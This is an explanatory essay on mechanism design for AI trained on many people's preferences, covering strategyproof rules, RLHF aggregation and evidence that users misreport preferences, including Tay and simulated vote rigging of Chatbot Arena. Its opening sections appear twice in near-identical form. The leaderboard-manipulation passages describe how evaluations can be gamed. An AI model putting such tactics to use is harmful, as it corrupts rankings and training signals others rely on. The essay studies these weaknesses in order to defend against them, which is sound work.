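# Mechanism design for AI systems that act on many people's preferences

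## What is mechanism design, and why would an AI system that serves many people need it?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that chooses the rules of a game. A game theorist predicts how people will bid in an existing auction, while a mechanism designer starts from the result the auction ought to produce and looks for rules under which self-interested bidders will produce it. The standard cases are elections, auctions and public decisions such as whether to build a bridge. Each requires one decision on behalf of many people, and the right decision depends on preferences that only those people know. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* describes the field as unusual within economics for its engineering outlook and compares its work to the design of algorithms and protocols.

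A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns people's reports about their preferences into an outcome and sometimes into payments. The idea comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), he described a game in 1960 in which participants send messages to a centre and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A company that trains a chatbot on the judgements of thousands of people runs something very like this, and so does an office whose staff share one AI assistant and have to settle how it behaves.

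An AI system with a single user scarcely needs the theory, and it helps to see why before adding more users.

### One user, then several

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the single-user case as a game between a human and a robot. Only the human knows the reward function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome. The robot receives the same reward as the human, so the human has reason to teach the robot the function and the robot has reason to learn it, even though the game's rules include neither goal.

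In their example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, this person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two paperclips, and assumes that people do what suits them best, learns only that the paperclip weight is above 0.5. If it started by treating every weight between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it now estimates the weight at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to this human, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2, provided that the robot interprets this as a sign that the human values the two items almost equally. The human departs from natural behaviour to teach the robot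 their preferences more accurately. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) solved larger games of this type and found the same teaching behaviour, with higher value for the human as a result.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remarked in passing that a version of their game with several humans and competing goals would resemble mechanism design. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) developed such a version in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. Their robot maximises some combined measure of everyone's reward, while each human still maximises their own. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and a person who understands how the robot learns well enough to teach it can also teach it something false.

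Suppose five people share an assistant with one strictness setting, from 0 (it carries out every request at once) to 10 (it asks for confirmation at every step). Their ideal settings are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and each person is better off the closer the setting is to their ideal. The operator asks for the five ideals and uses the average. If everyone answers honestly, the setting is 5. If the person whose ideal is 7 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.6, which is 1.4 from their ideal rather than 2. The person whose ideal is 9 benefits too. The other three each end up 0.6 further from their ideals, and the sum of the five distances grows from 12 to 12.6.

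Any of the five, not just the person at 7, could gain by misreporting if the other four were honest. The person at 2, for instance, can report 0 and pull the average down to 4.6. If all five realize this, the reports settle at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, all of them false, and the average settles at 4. The people at 2 and 3 would like a lower average but can't report less than 0, the people at 7 and 9 would like a higher one but can't report more than 10, and the person at 4 gets exactly 4 by reporting 0.

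This outcome is better for the group than the honest average, since the distances now sum to 11, but the improvement is luck. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) gives a formula for the point at which strategic reports to an averaging rule settle, and that point depends on where the scale ends. If the operator extends the scale to 20, adding only settings that none of the five wants, the reports settle at 0, 0, 0, 15 and 20. The setting then jumps from 4 to 7 and the distances sum to 14, even though nobody's wishes have changed.

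*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives the same arithmetic for people who rate a chatbot's responses from 0 to 10. Someone who thinks a response deserves a 3, and expects two others to give it a 6, can enter 0 and lower the average from 5 to 4. A median rule, which picks the middle rating, would give 6 either way.

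### What it means for a rule to be strategyproof

In mechanism design, a preference is private when only the person who holds it knows it. *Aggregation*, a Stanford University textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, uses the word differently. There, a private preference concerns only a person's own experience, and its opposite is a "nosy" preference about what others receive, such as the wish that an AI system give nobody instructions for building a bomb. Nosy preferences are common in disputes about AI behaviour, and they are still private in the mechanism design sense because the operator cannot look them up.

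A report is whatever a person tells or shows the system about their preferences. A misreport is a report that differs from the person's true preferences and that they make to get a better outcome. The outcome is the mechanism's result, such as a strictness setting, the winner of an auction, or a trained model. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person by their own standards. In the strictness example, it is minus the distance between the setting and the person's ideal. Social welfare is the sum or average of everyone's utilities, unless a source uses another measure.

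Fickinger and colleagues also mention an egalitarian measure of welfare, which considers only the worst-off person. When everyone reports honestly, the average is 5 and the worst-off person is the one at 9, who is four points from their ideal. After the person at 7 misreports, the largest distance falls to 3.6. The misreport therefore raises welfare by the egalitarian measure, even though it lowers welfare by the earlier one. A complaint that someone has harmed the group by gaming a system always assumes some way of combining people's welfare.

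A strategy is dominant for a person if it does at least as well as any other strategy whatever the other people do. A mechanism is strategyproof when honest reporting is dominant for everyone. In symbols, let t be a person's true preferences, r any other report that this person might make, R the reports of all the others, f the mechanism, and u(x, t) the utility of outcome x to someone with preferences t. The mechanism f is strategyproof if, for every person and every t, r and R,

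u(f(t, R), t) ≥ u(f(r, R), t).

Strategyproof mechanisms are also often called "truthful", "incentive compatible" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible". A mechanism is approximately strategyproof if the inequality can fail, but never by more than a stated small amount. Averaging is not strategyproof. When the others report 2, 3, 4 and 9, the person whose true ideal is 7 gets −2 from reporting 7 and −1.4 from reporting 10.

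The best-known strategyproof rule is an auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Suppose four people bid for an hour of a shared assistant's time. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so with bids of 2, 6, 4 and 1, the person who bid 6 wins and pays 4. A person's bid affects whether they win, but not the price they pay if they do. Bidding more than the hour is worth to them therefore changes the result only when they win at a price above that value, and bidding less changes it only when they lose an hour worth more to them than its price. Neither helps them, whatever the other three people bid.

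A weaker requirement is that honesty be a person's best choice if everyone else is honest. Economists call a mechanism with this property Bayesian incentive compatible, because the person averages over what the others might truthfully report, using known probabilities. Suppose two people compete for the hour. Each one's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, the higher report wins, and the winner pays half of their own report. If the other person is honest, a report of r wins with probability r/100, so someone with value v can expect to gain (r/100) × (v − r/2). This gain is largest at r = v, so honesty is the best choice. But if someone who values the hour at 80 dollars learns that the other person will report 20 whatever happens, honesty is no longer best, because a report of 21 wins the hour for 10.50 dollars and an honest report of 80 wins it for 40.

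So the weaker property holds only if people trust each other and agree about the probabilities. Nisan describes relying on it as the prevailing view in economics, and says computer scientists are more inclined to guard against the worst case. For an AI system that takes reports from strangers, the computer scientists' caution seems right to me as a default, though it has drawbacks.

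## What is mechanism design, and why would an AI system that serves many people need it?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose the rules of a game. While a game theorist predicts how people will bid in an existing auction, a mechanism designer starts from the result the auction ought to produce and looks for rules that will lead self-interested bidders to produce it. The standard cases are elections, auctions and public decisions such as whether to build a bridge. Each requires one decision on behalf of many people, and the right decision depends on preferences that only those people know. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, calls the field unusual within economics for its engineering outlook and compares its work to the design of algorithms and protocols.

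A mechanism is a rule, announced in advance, that turns people's reports about their preferences into an outcome and sometimes into payments. The idea comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), in 1960 he described a game in which participants send messages to a centre and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A company that trains a chatbot on the judgements of thousands of people runs something very like this, and so does an office whose staff share one AI assistant and have to settle how it behaves.

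An AI system with a single user scarcely needs the theory, and it helps to see why before adding more users.

### One user, then several

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the single-user case as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, which assigns a number to everything that might happen. The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach the robot and the robot a reason to learn, although the game specifies neither as a goal.

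In their own example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, this person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees someone make two paperclips, and assumes that people simply do what suits them best, learns only that the paperclip weight is above 0.5. If it began by treating every weight between 0 and 1 as equally likely, its estimate is now 0.75, and it makes 90 paperclips. Those are worth 46.8 to this human, whereas 50 of each would have been worth 50. The human can instead make one of each to show the robot that the two values are close. This gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2, provided that the robot interprets the choice that way. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues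 (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved larger games of this type and found the same teaching behaviour, with higher value for the human as a result.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remarked in passing that a version of their game with several humans and competing goals would resemble mechanism design. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues worked out such a version in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020). Their robot maximises some combined measure of everyone's reward, while each human still maximises their own. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and a person who understands how the robot learns can use that knowledge to mislead it as well as to teach it.

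For example, five people share an assistant with one strictness setting, from 0 (it carries out every request at once) to 10 (it stops for confirmation at every step). Their ideal settings are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9, and each person prefers the setting to be as close to their ideal as possible. The operator asks for the five ideals and uses the average, which is 5 if everyone answers honestly. If the person whose ideal is 7 reports 10 instead, the average rises to 5.6, and their distance from the setting shrinks from 2 to 1.4. The person whose ideal is 9 also benefits, but the other three each end up 0.6 further from their ideals, and the sum of the five distances grows from 12 to 12.6.

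Any of the five, not just the person at 7, could gain by misreporting if the other four were honest. The person at 2, for instance, could report 0 and pull the average down to 4.6. If all five do this, the reports settle at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, all of them false, and the average settles at 4. The people at 2 and 3 would like a lower average and the people at 7 and 9 a higher one, but they are already reporting the most extreme numbers the scale allows. The person at 4 gets exactly the average they want by reporting 0.

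This outcome is better for the group than the honest average, since the distances now sum to 11. But the improvement is luck, because it depends on where the scale ends. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) gives a formula for the point at which strategic reports to an averaging rule settle. Suppose the operator extends the scale to 20, adding only settings that none of the five users wants. By the formula, the reports then settle at 0, 0, 0, 15 and 20. The setting jumps from 4 to 7 and the distances sum to 14, even though nobody's wishes have changed.

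Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a similar example in which people rate a chatbot's responses from 0 to 10. Someone who thinks a response deserves a 3, and expects two others to give it a 6, can enter 0 and lower the average from 5 to 4. A median rule, which picks the middle rating, would give 6 either way.

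### What makes a rule strategyproof

In mechanism design, preferences are private when only the person who holds them knows them. Stanford University's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, uses the word differently. There, a private preference concerns only a person's own experience, and its opposite is a "nosy" preference about what others receive, such as the wish that an AI system give nobody instructions for building a bomb. Nosy preferences are common in disputes about AI behaviour, and they are still private in the mechanism design sense because the operator cannot look them up.

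A report is whatever a person tells or shows the system about their preferences, true or not. A misreport is a report that differs from the person's true preferences and is meant to get a better outcome. The outcome is the result of the mechanism, such as a strictness setting, the winner of an auction, or a trained model. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a person by their own standards. In the strictness example, it is the negative of the distance between the setting and the person's ideal. Social welfare is the sum or average of everyone's utilities, unless a source uses another measure.

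That last choice affects whether the misreport counts as harmful. Fickinger and colleagues mention an egalitarian alternative that measures only the welfare of the worst-off person. Under the honest average of 5, that is the person at 9, who is four points from their ideal. After the person at 7 misreports, the largest distance falls to 3.6. The same misreport therefore lowers welfare by one measure and raises it by another, so anyone who says that gaming a system has harmed the group is always assuming some way of combining people's welfare.

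A strategy is dominant for a person if it does at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other people do. A mechanism is strategyproof when honest reporting is dominant for everyone. In symbols, let t be a person's true preferences, r any other report that this person might make, R the reports of all the others, f the mechanism, and u(x, t) the utility of outcome x to someone with preferences t. The mechanism f is strategyproof if, for every person and every t, r and R,

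u(f(t, R), t) ≥ u(f(r, R), t).

Much of the literature calls strategyproof mechanisms "truthful", "incentive compatible" or "dominant-strategy incentive compatible". If the inequality can fail, but never by more than a stated small amount, the mechanism is approximately strategyproof. Averaging is not strategyproof. If the others report 2, 3, 4 and 9, a person whose true ideal is 7 gets −2 by reporting 7 and −1.4 by reporting 10.

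The best-known strategyproof rule is an auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If four people bid 2, 6, 4 and 1 for an hour of a shared assistant's time, the person who bid 6 wins and pays 4. A person's bid affects whether they win, but not the price they pay if they do. Bidding more than the hour is worth to them changes the result only if they win at a price above that value. Bidding less changes the result only if they lose an hour they could have won for less than it was worth to them. Neither helps them, whatever the other three people bid.

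A weaker requirement is that honesty be a person's best choice if everyone else is honest. Economists call a mechanism with this property Bayesian incentive compatible, because each person averages over what the others might truthfully report, using known probabilities. For example, suppose two people compete for the hour. Each one's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, the higher report wins, and the winner pays half of their own report. If the other person is honest, a report of r wins with probability r/100, so someone with value v can expect to gain (r/100) × (v − r/2). That expression is largest at r = v, so honesty is the best choice when the other person is honest. But suppose one person values the hour at 80 dollars and has learned that the other will report 20. That person would pay 40 dollars after honestly reporting 80 but only 10.50 after reporting 21,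 and would win either way, so honesty is no longer the best choice.

According to Nisan, economists usually use the weaker property, while computer scientists tend to guard against the worst case. An AI system often collects reports from strangers who may suspect each other of exaggerating, so the stronger property is safer there. It is also much harder to achieve, because when three or more outcomes can win and people may rank them in any order, the only rules without payments or chance that have it are those that let a single person decide.

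### The revelation principle

A designer can choose from endlessly many mechanisms, such as sealed bids, open bidding, repeated rounds of voting, and budgets of points. The revelation principle makes the search manageable by narrowing it to direct mechanisms, in which people simply report their preferences. For any mechanism, some direct mechanism achieves the same result as the original does when people play it as well as they can, and it makes honest reporting their best strategy.

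The proof starts with any mechanism in which each person has a best strategy, meaning a plan that assigns a message to each set of preferences they might have. The new mechanism adds a computer that takes people's reported preferences and sends the old mechanism the messages their plans assign. If someone with preferences t could gain by reporting r, they could also have gained in the old mechanism by sending the message for r instead of the one for t. That is impossible because their plan was already best, so honesty is a best strategy in the new mechanism. Honesty is dominant if the old strategies were dominant, but if they were best only when others also played their best strategies, honesty is best only when others are honest.

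This construction produces the auction that charges winners half their report, starting from an ordinary sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays their own bid. In the ordinary auction, two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 100 do best against each other by bidding half of what the hour is worth to them. The direct version does the halving for them. Brown University's *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025) describes the gain as turning a game-theoretic problem into a decision-theoretic one. The designer no longer has to predict how bidders will strategize and can check directly whether honest reporting is each bidder's best choice.

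Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, a year after Hurwicz had introduced incentive compatibility. In 1979, Roger Myerson and, separately, Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin extended it to the Bayesian setting. Myerson later applied it to auctions and regulation. Novikov notes that V. N. Burkov had formulated a related "fair play principle" in Moscow in 1969, in a research tradition that Western economists did not cite.

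Much of the principle's usefulness lies in showing that a goal is impossible. If no honest direct mechanism can achieve the goal, no mechanism can. The Nobel Prize summary gives the example of a piano with one owner and one possible buyer, each of whom alone knows what the piano is worth to them. No direct mechanism with voluntary participation and honest reports trades the piano exactly when the buyer values it more than the owner does, so haggling, take-it-or-leave-it offers and every other procedure must sometimes miss a good trade.

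For the five people with the strictness setting, the computer in front of the averaging rule would take in 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 and return 4. The short proof isn't enough here, because the person at 4 reported 0 only in response to the others' reports. Novikov warns that when people's best messages depend on each other's preferences, honesty in the direct version requires a separate proof. He gives one for averaging, showing that the direct version is strategyproof and returns the middle value among the five true ideals and four fixed numbers that come from the scale (here 2, 4, 6 and 8).

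The principle guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no one gains by departing alone. People may not end up in the honest one, since the same mechanism may have other equilibria with worse outcomes. Maskin's 1977 work began a separate theory of how to rule those out.

The proof also assumes that the designer keeps to the rule. People can safely give the computer their true preferences because it then acts on them as announced. If the operator of the shared assistant could read the honest reports and then pick any setting it liked, the proof would no longer hold. Economists who studied central planning called this problem the ratchet effect. If a manager reveals how much a factory can produce, the factory gets a higher target next year, so the manager hides capacity this year. The Nobel Prize summary adds that we should expect the choice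 of an institution to reflect its designer's interests, which would include those of an AI company that collects preferences.

An honest report of someone's preferences can also be too long to write down. According to Stanford University's chapter, a bidder in an auction of many items may have to state a value for every subset, and 20 items have more than a million subsets. No one could write down their preferences over everything a chatbot might say, so AI developers collect fragments of them.

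### How RLHF turns comparisons into behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known way of doing this. In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues described it as the main method that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google use to make language models controllable. It has four steps, and people have a different kind of influence at each.

First, the developer samples two outputs for the same prompt, and a labeler, a person whose judgements help to train the model, picks the one they prefer. Labelers can influence the final model only through these choices, whether they make them honestly or not, and the developer has already limited that influence by deciding whom to hire and which pairs to show them.

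Next comes a formula that connects choices to scores. RLHF usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that a labeler attaches a score r to each output and prefers output A to output B with probability

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50 per cent for a gap of 0, 73 per cent for a gap of 1 and 95 per cent for a gap of 3. Because the formula treats consistent choices as a sign of strong feeling, labelers can exaggerate without ever stating a number. Over a hundred similar pairs, an honest labeler with a gap of 1 picks the A-like output about 73 times. A labeler who picks it 95 times appears to care three times as much. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) defines misreporting as making choices with the probabilities that would fit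 a set of scores other than the labeler's own.

The developer then fits a reward model, usually a neural network that takes an output and returns a score, so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This combines all the labelers' choices into one set of scores. Suppose ten labelers judge the same pair, and six choose A while four choose B. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 0.4. Ten people who all found A very slightly better could have produced the same record, so the scores cannot distinguish a divided group from a nearly indifferent one. Conitzer and colleagues trace this to the method's assumption that everyone's choices reflect a single true reward function plus noise. When labelers differ, fitting one function to all of them aggregates their preferences in a way that nobody chose and that is hard to inspect. The fit also gives more weight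 to labelers who supply more comparisons, and it extends their choices to prompts they never saw.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its outputs earn high scores. A small difference in scores can become a large difference in behaviour, because an optimiser that only maximises the score produces the highest-scoring output every time, whether it leads by 0.4 or by 4. Developers reduce this effect by limiting how much training can change the model, but a labeler whose judgments decide which of two closely scored outputs ranks higher can still change the model's behaviour considerably.

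The trained model is the outcome of the mechanism, and labelers with a stake in it care about what it does. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore define a labeler's utility as the average reward of the finished model's behaviour, measured by that labeler's own true scores, and social welfare as the mean of these utilities. A labeler who maximises this utility will use each comparison to influence the finished model, and will answer honestly only if honesty moves the model in the direction they want. To work out how an answer will move the model, a labeler needs some knowledge of the training method and of the other labelers. Conitzer and colleagues grant that labelers who lack either kind of knowledge may be less tempted to misreport, but they compare relying on this ignorance to securing a computer by obscurity.

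## Do people really misreport their preferences to AI systems?

So far we have assumed that people will misreport their preferences when it benefits them. Whether they do is hard to establish empirically, because an operator sees people's reports but not their preferences. Suppose someone in the office enters 10 for the shared assistant's strictness. Their ideal may be 7 and they may be trying to pull the average up, they may have pushed the slider to the end without reading the question, or they may be angry with their colleagues and want an assistant that nobody can use.

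The cause of misreporting matters because different causes need different remedies. A strategyproof rule removes any gain from exaggerating, but it can't make an inattentive person read the question. It also can't stop someone who wants to wreck the assistant from honestly reporting that preference.

### Telling strategy from carelessness and malice

Strategic misreports depend on what people believe about the mechanism, so the most direct test is to change only that belief. The operator could tell some staff that it will average their answers and others that it will only file them. People in the second group should exaggerate less, while careless answers should be equally noisy in both groups. This test can't distinguish self-interest from sabotage, because a saboteur also takes the rule into account. To tell them apart, the operator needs other evidence of what the person wants, such as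 messages explaining their plan to friends.

Careless and deliberate errors also differ in direction, as *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) showed with data from Chatbot Arena. On this public website, since renamed Arena, visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, much as a developer fits a reward model, and ranks the models by score. The researchers took about 55,000 published votes, treated them as sincere, and replaced a tenth of them with random votes to imitate visitors who don't care. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. When they instead made a tenth of the votes favour a chosen model, that model rose every time, in one case from 36th place to 29th.

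A real operator has no manipulation-free set of votes for comparison, and honest people often disagree. Zhao and colleagues recruited four motivated computer science students, gave them unlimited time, and had them rate answers to open-ended questions on points such as reasoning and writing style. On a scale from 0 for chance agreement to 100 for complete agreement, the highest of their twenty agreement scores was 27, and five were below zero. An operator who discards votes that differ from the majority will therefore discard many sincere ones. A manipulator can also avoid detection by asking questions on which nobody expects agreement. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models instead, because people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better.

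### What listeners did when they learned what an algorithm tracks

The best experimental evidence comes from music recommendation. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes naive users, who respond to each song based only on how much they like it, from strategic users, who also consider how their response will affect later recommendations. The experiment varied what users believed about the algorithm and whether they expected any recommendations at all, because both should change a strategic user's behaviour.

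The researchers built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They excluded 93 for technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme behaviour, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. Half had read that the system would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, while the other half had read that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another third that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song, and told the rest neither. In fact the player chose every song at random from the same pool, so the algorithm's choices could not have caused any difference between the groups.

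People who believed the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for people who believed it tracked listening time. The group given no information fell in between, about three songs from either. Promising people recommendations had an effect of similar size, adding 3.6 likes and dislikes, 3.0 skips within a song's first five seconds, and 6.9 other clicks on the player. People who expected recommendations also spent less time on each song, as if they were sorting music for the algorithm rather than enjoying it.

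Cen and colleagues considered whether participants were merely doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. They point out that the group told about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes, though its instructions never mentioned them, and that each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose and could not easily guess the other. These are good arguments, but one result fits poorly with the strategic interpretation. If people adjust their signals to get better recommendations, a description of the algorithm should matter more to those who expect to receive recommendations. The researchers found no significant difference of this kind. They suggest that participants already shared a belief that likes count most and acted on it regardless of what they had read. Some people may also simply give an algorithm whatever signals they are told it uses.

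A higher count of likes also doesn't prove that any of them were false. The researchers could not observe anyone's true tastes, and people who expect recommendations may just take more care to express what they really like. Clearer examples of misreporting came after the experiment, when the researchers surveyed participants about whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. One participant hated a song by the band Blink-182 but liked the band and its genre, so they gave the song a thumbs-up to get more of the same. Another withheld the thumbs-up from songs they enjoyed, because they might like only one song by an artist and didn't want a feed full of similar songs. Others kept several accounts or browsed privately.

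About 47 per cent of the answers described deliberate steering of this sort, 28 per cent did not, and the rest were unclear. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it classed as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them, so the 47 per cent figure is uncertain. The researchers also say that the answers may not represent the general population.

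Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) took up the same question, but asked people to describe their own behaviour and compared their answers with those of language models built to imitate them. This comparison can show whether the imitations resemble people's accounts of themselves, but not whether people change what they do when the algorithm changes.

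The music study also differs from the office assistant in what people stand to gain. Each listener was shaping their own recommendations, and the system was designed to please that same listener. The person who endorsed a song they hated was teaching the system, much like the human in the paperclip example. So the experiment is evidence that ordinary people form beliefs about a learning system and act on them. A theory of manipulation also requires that they would mislead the system at someone else's expense, which the experiment doesn't show.

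Some users do try to change what others see. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared posts partly to influence other people's feeds, because they believed the platform was suppressing marginalised groups. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 American adults about engaging with or avoiding content to affect their own or other people's recommendations. The paper presents the survey results as examples rather than robust statistics. This behaviour is strategic, and the people doing it often see it as a public service. Whether it raises social welfare depends on what the other users wanted.

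### Tay

Microsoft's Tay is the standard example of users corrupting an AI system. Microsoft released the chatbot on Twitter in 2016 and designed it to learn conversation from the tweets it received. According to Fickinger and colleagues, a group of pranksters had it mixing racist remarks into its replies in less than 24 hours. The researchers attribute this partly to the pranksters knowing that they were training a system, which let them treat each message as a way to change it. The pranksters then sent a great many very extreme messages.

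Tay is good evidence that people will deliberately steer a system that learns from them, but weak evidence of strategic misreporting. Fickinger and colleagues compare the extreme messages to exaggerated preferences, like a report of 10 from someone whose ideal is 7. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the pranksters may have wanted the offensive chatbot they got. In that case they reported their preferences accurately, and a strategyproof rule would have given them no reason to behave differently. The number of messages is a separate problem, since it let a small group outweigh everybody else, much as fake accounts do.

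### Votes in public chatbot rankings

Chatbot rankings give some people a commercial motive to misreport their preferences, since a high rank brings a developer publicity, funding and customers. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the temptation to cheat grows as the rankings become more influential. A developer's employee who votes for the company's model without believing its answer is better is misreporting in the sense used in mechanism design.

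Several research teams have measured how much such votes could change a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that altering the ranking took roughly a thousand votes in an offline copy of Chatbot Arena without bot protection and other defences. That figure leaves out the many pairings in which the favoured model doesn't appear. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) counted those too, and found that the same approach took more than 10,000 votes to gain a single place. But Chatbot Arena fits all the models' scores together, so votes on other models can also help the favoured one. When the simulated manipulator used every vote in this way, hundreds were enough to improve the model's rank, even with about 1.7 million past votes already counted.

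Fleisig and colleagues worked with a smaller public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes raised models by two or three places, and up to 10,000 raised some by as many as 20. Models in second to fourth place were harder to move, partly because they had already taken part in more comparisons. When the researchers combined false votes with other tactics, such as choosing prompts that suit the favoured model, the largest gain was 45 places.

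All these figures come from simulations on past votes. They estimate what a manipulator could achieve but don't show whether anyone has tried. The team that produced the thousand-vote estimate also worked with the site's developers on defences that, by its own analysis, make manipulation substantially more expensive. However, Zhao and colleagues got automated votes past the live site's bot checks in October 2024, entering only ties to avoid distorting the ranking. They also noted that no study had yet examined what motivates ordinary visitors, so they could not estimate what share of real votes was careless.

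A few votes can change which AI model ranks first, even if nobody is coordinating to manipulate the ranking. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first by removing 2 of 57,477 votes. In both votes, the leading model had lost to one ranked below 40th. The voters may have clicked the wrong button, had unusual taste, or wanted to hurt the leader, but we can't tell which from two isolated votes.

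Developers can also manipulate a ranking without tampering with the votes. The software developer Simon Willison recounts that when Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, the version at the top of the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. The voters may have been sincere, but they were judging a different version.

People have similar suspicions about Community Notes, the feature of the social network X in which volunteers write corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. X publishes a note only if people who have usually disagreed with each other rate it helpful. A bloc that always votes together therefore can't publish a note by numbers alone, though some of its members could first build up a record of siding with the opposite camp. Elon Musk, who owns X, wrote in February 2025 that governments and traditional media were increasingly gaming the system, but he gave no figures. Coordination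 would be hard to prove, because a hundred people who reject the same note within an hour may be following instructions, or they may read the same accounts and sincerely agree. Stronger evidence would be raters who build up a moderate record on unimportant notes and abandon it whenever a particular politician comes up.

### Paid labelers

The most important preference reports for RLHF come from paid labelers, and there appears to be no published study in which they gave false comparisons to steer a model. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, judge that misreporting is not a major issue for chatbots and other current AI platforms. They expect it to matter more as algorithms enter more consequential areas and the people affected begin to argue openly about how those algorithms should behave. They cite no data for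 either claim.

People's reasons to misreport their preferences probably depend on how the result affects them. A labeler is usually one of many, may never use the finished model, and is paid the same however it behaves, so they have more reason to hurry than to lie. Patients would have more reason to lie if they were comparing rules for allocating kidneys, one of the subjects on which Wojtowicz and colleagues test their methods. Each patient would know which rule favoured people like them, and might care about little else.

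Any protection that comes from labelers' ignorance of the training method could disappear quickly. In the music experiment, a short notice about what the algorithm tracked changed how people used the buttons. A company that explains its training process to labelers, even for good reasons, could similarly change how they make comparisons.

A developer could test for strategic misreporting by adapting the music experiment. It would randomly split labelers into two groups, so that the groups had similar tastes, and give both the same pairs of outputs on a subject they care about. It would tell one group that their choices will train a model that they and others will use, and the other that their choices are only for practice. If the first group's choices were merely more consistent, its members probably took more care. If labelers were misreporting strategically, those on each side of a dispute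 should favour their own side more strongly when they believed their answers counted, and the gap between the two sides should change again if the developer announced a different way of combining the answers.

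## Can the usual ways of training AI on human preferences be gamed?

Even if few paid labelers misreport their preferences today, a developer should know what would happen if some started to. That depends on how the training method combines their comparisons. The standard method pools everyone's choices and fits one reward model to them. Some newer methods fit a separate reward function for each labeler and then combine these, so that a single set of scores doesn't hide disagreements. Labelers can game both kinds of method, in slightly different ways.

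### Separate reward functions

Kleine Buening and colleagues examined one of the newer methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare. It estimates each labeler's reward function from that labeler's own comparisons, adds up the estimates, and trains the model to produce the output with the highest total. It is called pessimistic because it uses cautious estimates where data are scarce, but this caution makes no difference in the researchers' counterexample, which assumes unlimited data.

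The example has two labelers and two possible outputs, a and b, each scored on two features. The researchers leave the features abstract, but they could be detail and caution. Output a scores 1/2 on both, and b scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on caution. A labeler values an output by multiplying each feature's score by a personal weight and adding the results. Labeler 1 has weights (1, 0) and so cares only about detail, while labeler 2 has weights (0, 1) and cares only about caution.

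| | Output a | Output b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value to labeler 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to labeler 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
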